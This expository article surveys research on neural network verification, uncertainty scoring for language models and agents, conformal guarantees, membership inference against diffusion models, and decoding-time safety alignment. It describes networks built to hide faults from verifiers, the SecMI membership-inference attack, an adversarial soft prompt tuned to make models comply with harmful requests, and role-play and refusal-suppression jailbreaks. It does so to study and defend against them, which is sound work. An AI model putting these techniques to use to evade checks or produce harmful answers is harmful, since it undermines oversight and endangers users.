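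Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output a computer produces. They built networks that classified about 98% of digits correctly in some computing environments and almost none in others. Every verifier they tested, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, missed the hidden fault in at least one of these networks.

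Someone had to design those networks to deceive, so the experiment mainly concerns models from untrusted suppliers. In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to matter when the margin is close to zero. It can't be dismissed there, since Szász and colleagues point to other work that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering operations. They suggest fixing the precision and order of operations in the deployed network and making the verifier follow them exactly. Without strong assumptions like these, they expect sound verification to require a prohibitive amount of computation.

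Verifying the program code itself is another option. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers solved 11% correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%, so this approach is far from replacing tools like α,β-CROWN.

VNN-COMP changed its treatment of rounding in 2026. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't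 use that counterexample to penalise others. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run is also rounded, so borderline cases can still depend on the machine.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma provides one. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. In 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used this lemma in an independent checker for Marabou's proofs.

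The TorchLean project does something similar in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to LeanDojo's *Verification*, external tools may search for a certificate, but the project treats their answer as an assumption until Lean has checked it. LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* adds that users can prove limits on rounding error under stated assumptions, although the proofs don't cover the GPU code. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require certificates eventually, but in 2026 a "proved" answer still didn't need one.

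### How many images the proofs cover

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All results are percentages.

| Images and perturbation limit | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
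| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

In 2020 Xu and colleagues' best network had a certified accuracy of about 33% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and six years of work have added only about two points. Accuracy on unaltered images rose much more, from 46% to 57%, but an error rate above 40% still rules out most practical uses. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from about 16% to 28%.

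The timeouts help show whether the verifier or the network limits certified accuracy. At 8/255, proving every unfinished case would add at most 1.34 points for the standard network, so a better verifier would hardly help and progress has to come from training. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy could be between 60% and about 75%, so the verifier is the main limit. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those tasks took about 35 days of computing.

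Verification works much better on networks with few inputs. The 45 networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only five inputs each. When researchers first verified these networks, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

### Larger networks and language models

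The largest network in VNN-COMP is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision Transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the problems on them. The designers had removed the easy Transformer problems, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines enclose such products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

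Language models are far larger. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt on GPT-2, which has 124 million, to certify that the model's choice of next word fragment stays the same when the numbers representing a short text change slightly. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at one perturbation size, but some of the certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 reduced the share certified to 40% and left no known errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Because the factor was chosen through tests, this is strong experimental evidence rather than a sound proof.

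Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen also target large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026), where they work towards a new way to enclose the values inside such a model. Some competitors, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, offer statistical guarantees for networks too large for a full proof. These guarantees hold with a stated probability, so rare failures are still possible.

A more modest approach is to verify a small network that filters a language model's inputs. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One version detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems. Each proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence. A new rewording might fall outside the box,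 because nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

### Choosing the right property

The competition includes a small version of YOLOv2, one of the detectors that Xu's adversarial T-shirt fooled. The property requires at least one box to still find the object when every pixel can change by a limited amount. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images. None of these proofs would protect against the shirt, which changes only a few pixels but changes them by a large amount. Raising the pixel limit enough to include every possible shirt would also include pictures with no visible person, and the property would then be false.

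Other benchmarks describe physical changes directly. MetaRoom tests whether an indoor-object classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), by Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues, deliberately calls the conditions that current tools check "properties" rather than "specifications". A version of the VNN-LIB format introduced in 2026 can express more of the conditions engineers need, such as those that compare two networks or two runs of the same one.

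The aircraft benchmark comes closer to a real requirement, since its properties concern the advice a pilot would receive. Of its 186 problems, 139 have proofs and 47 have counterexamples. A counterexample is an exact situation in which the advice breaks a rule, so an engineer can judge whether the network or the rule is at fault. But each property covers only one piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds. In a 2026 report on a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, Sasaki and colleagues note that VNN-COMP mostly checks a network on its own, while ARCH-COMP checks systems in which a network's output affects its next input.

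VNN-COMP includes some control problems by building the machine's behaviour into the network. One benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team concerns a controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier must prove that a measure of distance from the target state, called a Lyapunov function, behaves as stability requires throughout a region. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, and no other verifier solved more than nine. To keep the task manageable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only if that network is accurate enough, which someone has to establish separately.

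## Measuring uncertainty, privacy and safety in generative models

A robustness proof needs a fixed list of classes, which a language model that answers in free text doesn't have. Any sentence with the right meaning counts as correct, and nobody can list all the wrong ones. Language models are also too large for today's sound verifiers. Xu's work on generative models therefore offers scores and error rates instead of proofs. His profile at City University of Hong Kong lists uncertainty quantification, the study of such scores, as a main research area.

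### SAR: giving more weight to the words that matter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible token a probability p. The surprisal of the token it picks is −log p, which is zero for a certain choice and grows as the choice becomes less likely. A surprisal of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82%, and 2.0 to 14%. The predictive entropy of an answer s to a prompt x is the sum of its surprisals:

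PE(s, x) = −Σ log p(zᵢ | earlier tokens, x)

A high value suggests that the model was unsure. In practice, researchers average the value over several sampled answers. Long answers score higher just because they have more tokens, so a common variant divides the sum by the number of tokens.

Both versions treat all tokens alike. Duan, Cheng and colleagues argued in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) that this lets unimportant words dominate the score. In their example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume replies "density of an object". Only "density" matters, yet "of" had a very high surprisal, probably because the answer could just as well have ended after one word. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, they found that most tokens contributed little to the meaning but together accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. The paper appeared at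 the ACL conference in 2024, with Jinhao Duan of Drexel as first author and Xu as corresponding author.

Their method, SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. A separate, smaller network g rates the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and the relevance of a token is

R(zᵢ) = 1 − g(x with s, x with s but without zᵢ)

Dividing each relevance by the total for the answer gives weights wᵢ that add up to 1. The token-level score is then

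tokenSAR(s, x) = −Σ wᵢ log p(zᵢ | earlier tokens, x)

In a made-up example, an answer has three tokens with surprisals 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3, which gives a plain average of 0.83. If the first token carries the meaning and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted score is 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.39, so the answer looks fairly certain. Swapping the first two surprisals leaves the plain average at 0.83 but raises the weighted score to 1.65, because the token that carries the meaning now has the high surprisal.

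The second step compares whole answers. The model answers the same question K times, and an answer gains credit when the others mean something similar:

E(sⱼ) = −log [ p(sⱼ) + (1/t) Σ g(sⱼ, sₖ) p(sₖ) ], summing over every k other than j

The final score is the average of E over the K answers. Duan and colleagues set t to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other answers by 1,000, but t = 1 gave almost the same results. Full SAR combines both steps by replacing each probability p(s) with exp(−tokenSAR).

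The closest earlier method was semantic entropy, from Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues, which sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It needs a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing, whereas SAR uses a graded similarity. When Duan and colleagues checked such yes-or-no decisions by hand for 120 questions with long answers, they judged about 37% to be undesirable.

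### How well SAR separates right answers from wrong ones

For the main test, each model gave its most likely answer to a question, and software marked the answer correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The model then produced five or ten more answers for the uncertainty score. The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect uncertainty score.

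The table shows averages for four chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters (Vicuna in two sizes, WizardLM and LLaMA-2-chat) on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ.

| Uncertainty score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lexical similarity (shared wording among answers) | 0.555 |
| Predictive entropy, divided by length | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.675 |
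| SAR, token step only | 0.678 |
| SAR, both steps | 0.724 |
| SAR, sentence step only | 0.727 |

Nearly all of the improvement over predictive entropy comes from comparing whole answers. Reweighting the tokens, the idea that motivated the paper, added only 0.003, although its gain over length-adjusted predictive entropy, its nearest equivalent, was larger. On OPT-30b, an older model without chat training, both steps helped. Each alone reached 0.723 on CoQA, and together they reached 0.748, compared with 0.726 for semantic entropy. On medical exam questions, SAR beat semantic entropy by three to five points on MedMCQA and roughly matched it on MedQA.

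SAR also requires fairly little computation. With two sampled answers, the sentence step took half as long as predictive entropy with five and still had a higher AUROC. But SAR needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Scores that use only the text of the answers have since outperformed SAR. In *ConU*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared SAR with several of these scores on five chat models. One of them, Deg, was developed by another group and measures how closely the sampled answers resemble each other. Its average was higher than SAR's on all four datasets, for example 0.817 against 0.788 on TriviaQA and 0.651 against 0.620 on MedMCQA. SAR still beat semantic entropy on all four. Duan and Xu co-wrote both *ConU* and the SAR paper, so the comparison isn't independent, but they had no obvious reason to make their own earlier method look worse.

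The more basic objection to all of these scores is that a model may repeat a popular misconception from its training in every sample. The answers then agree, so SAR gives a wrong answer low uncertainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's most frequent answer may be wrong, and reply that the score still measures the model's uncertainty. That is true, but users usually want to know whether the answer is right, and the model's consistency can't show that unless someone compares the scores with known answers.

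### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into a guarantee about error rates. ConU applies it to free-form answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects N calibration questions with known answers. For each question, the model produces several answers, and the method records the uncertainty score of a correct one. It then sorts these N scores in ascending order and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. For a new question, it returns every sampled answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

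With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same pool as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with a probability of 90%. In general,

P(the returned set contains a correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee applies to the set of answers, not to any single answer in it. It holds on average over questions, so a method could meet a 10% error limit while making most of its mistakes on one topic. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference, and that at least one of the sampled answers is correct.

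Wang and colleagues tested ConU on seven models and four datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. At α = 0.1 the sets contained a correct answer in 90.2% to 100% of cases, and their average size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers. An answer counted as correct if a similarity model rated it close enough to the reference, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those ratings are.

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, including Xu, showed how much depends on the two assumptions. It pointed out that earlier methods, including ConU, had dropped calibration questions for which the model never produced a correct answer, making the calibration set easier than the questions people will really ask. Keeping those questions limits how low an error rate any method can guarantee. For about a third of the medical questions, none of Qwen2.5-14B's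 ten samples was correct, so no threshold could bring the error rate below about a third.

The exchangeability assumption can fail even more badly. Wang and colleagues calibrated a standard method on psychology questions, with a permitted error rate of 28%, and tried it on 13 other subjects. In mathematics the sets missed the correct answer 83% of the time. SConU tries to detect such cases by computing, for each new question,

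p = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as much uncertainty) / (N + 1)

If p is very low, the model is less certain than it was on nearly all the calibration questions, and the system declines to answer. This reduced the error rate in mathematics to 15%. A stricter version, which counts a calibration question only if the method would have handled it correctly, kept the error rate within the limit across subjects.

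This filter rejects a question only when the model is unusually unsure, so a question the model answers confidently but wrongly gets a high p-value and passes. SConU gives no answer to the questions it rejects, and Wang and colleagues leave handling them to future work.

### Uncertainty across an agent's steps

A language model used as an agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. A system that scores the uncertainty of each step separately may miss uncertainty that began earlier. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two folders, and the folder it opens determines its next command. The second step looks certain, although the agent could easily have run a different command.

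Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separated these two sources of uncertainty. Xu was again the corresponding author. For the second decision y₂, given a first decision y₁ and a task x, the split is

H(y₂ | x) = H(y₂ | y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁ | x)

H is entropy, the average surprisal. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains about the second decision once the first is known. The second term is the mutual information between the two decisions, or the uncertainty the second decision inherits from the first. In the folder example, the first term is zero and the second is one bit. Later steps inherit uncertainty from every earlier decision.

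Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible course of action, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of steps. Instead, UProp samples ten decisions at each step, follows one of them, and repeats the whole task ten times. The more the ten decisions differ, the more uncertainty the step passes on. UProp compares decisions by matching their text, so it may treat two commands that do the same thing in different words as different.

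The team tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks in a Linux system and on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 on the Linux tasks and 0.628 on the search questions. The best older score, predictive entropy averaged over the steps, had 0.748 and 0.593. SAR's sentence step did slightly worse than predictive entropy, so its advantage on single questions did not extend to agents.

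Leaving out the inherited term lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by four to seven points, which supports the main idea. Still, 0.628 is not far above guessing, and ten complete runs per task take time. Repeating a task is also impractical when its actions have lasting effects, such as sending messages or moving money.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

Membership inference means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. This matters to patients and artists whose scans or pictures may have been used without permission. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied this for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Xu was also the corresponding author of this paper, which appeared at ICML.

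A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to its training images. Training reduces its errors on those images, so it tends to reconstruct them more accurately than other images. A test called SecMI adds noise to an image in a fixed, repeatable way, has the model undo one step, and measures the squared difference between the result and the image as it was at that step. A small error suggests that the image was in the training data.

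Duan and colleagues trained models on half of the images in each of four standard collections and kept the other half for comparison. Using a simple cut-off on the error, SecMI classified 81% of images correctly on average, with an AUROC of 0.881. Methods designed for older image generators mostly did little better than chance. A small network trained on the pattern of errors raised the accuracy to 89%, but it needed some images whose membership was already known.

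These averages are little help in judging how far to trust a positive result for one image. When the cut-off was strict enough to wrongly flag only 1% of unused images, the method identified 9% to 13% of the training images, and the network version identified 27% to 38%. An artist who needed firm evidence would therefore usually get none, even with these small models.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Duan and colleagues tried SecMI on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, and obtained an AUROC of about 0.70. But they took the training images from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web, and the unused images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so SecMI may partly have detected the difference between the two collections. They criticise another team for a comparison of this kind because it makes the task much easier. However, version 1.4 of Stable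 Diffusion had not completed a full pass through its training images, so some images counted as training images had never been used. This may have lowered the score. A convincing test would need used and unused images from the same source.

Two other papers suggest that the size of the training set matters. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), by Hu and Pang, reports that the attacks become harder as the set grows, though they still identify some training images far more reliably than chance. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) finds diffusion models vulnerable when the training set is small, but otherwise about as resistant as an older type of generator. High success rates on a few tens of thousands of images therefore can't be assumed to hold for models trained on hundreds of millions. SecMI also needs the model's intermediate results, which commercial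 services rarely provide.

Hu and Pang found that differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single training item, weakened their attacks but badly damaged the model's output. In experiments by Duan and colleagues, a model trained this way did not learn to produce usable images.

### Steering a language model away from harmful answers

Xu's paper at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses an attack as part of the defence, as his work on graphs did. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. Xiaoyun Zhang and Zhengyue Zhao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were joint first authors, and Xu was one of the four other authors. The method and results below are from the first version, *Adversarial Contrastive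 Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

The method places a "soft prompt" in front of the user's request. This is a list of numbers that the model processes as if it were text and that can be tuned using gradients. For each model, the team tuned a safeguarding prompt, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt, which makes it more likely to comply with them. Tuning took less than three minutes and used 600 example answers to 200 requests. Half of the requests were harmless, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

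When the model writes an answer, it runs once with each prompt. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the method combines them:

final score = safeguarding score − α × adversarial score

The team set α to 0.5. In an example with invented numbers, the safeguarding run gives "Sure" 3.2 and "Sorry" 3.0, so the model would start to comply. If the adversarial run gives them 5.0 and 1.0, subtracting half of those scores leaves 0.7 for "Sure" and 2.5 for "Sorry", and the model begins a refusal instead. The adversarial prompt reveals which tokens lead towards a harmful answer, and the subtraction makes them less likely.

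The team tested seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of 100 harmful requests and used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Ordinary written safety prompt | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 98.6% |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6% | 75.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| Average of all seven | 71.4% | 92.4% |

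The percentages are the share of answers that were harmless. The method removed about three quarters of the harmful answers on average, with the largest gains on models that had little or no safety training. The best earlier method of this kind, which subtracts the scores from a run without any safety prompt, reached 85.4%. Subtraction works less well with hand-written prompts because the two runs differ less.

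Zhao and colleagues also tested the Mistral model against two known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defence raised the share of harmless answers from 21% to 75% under a role-playing jailbreak, and from 44% to 96% under one that forbids the usual phrases of refusal. Both jailbreaks existed before the defence, so these figures don't cover attackers who adapt to it.

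On ordinary tasks the method had little effect on average, although the test covered only three models and 100 requests from each of two collections. But Guanaco 7B got noticeably worse, with its answers beating those of an older OpenAI model 85% of the time, down from 92%. The method also needs more computation for each answer because it runs the model twice for every token.
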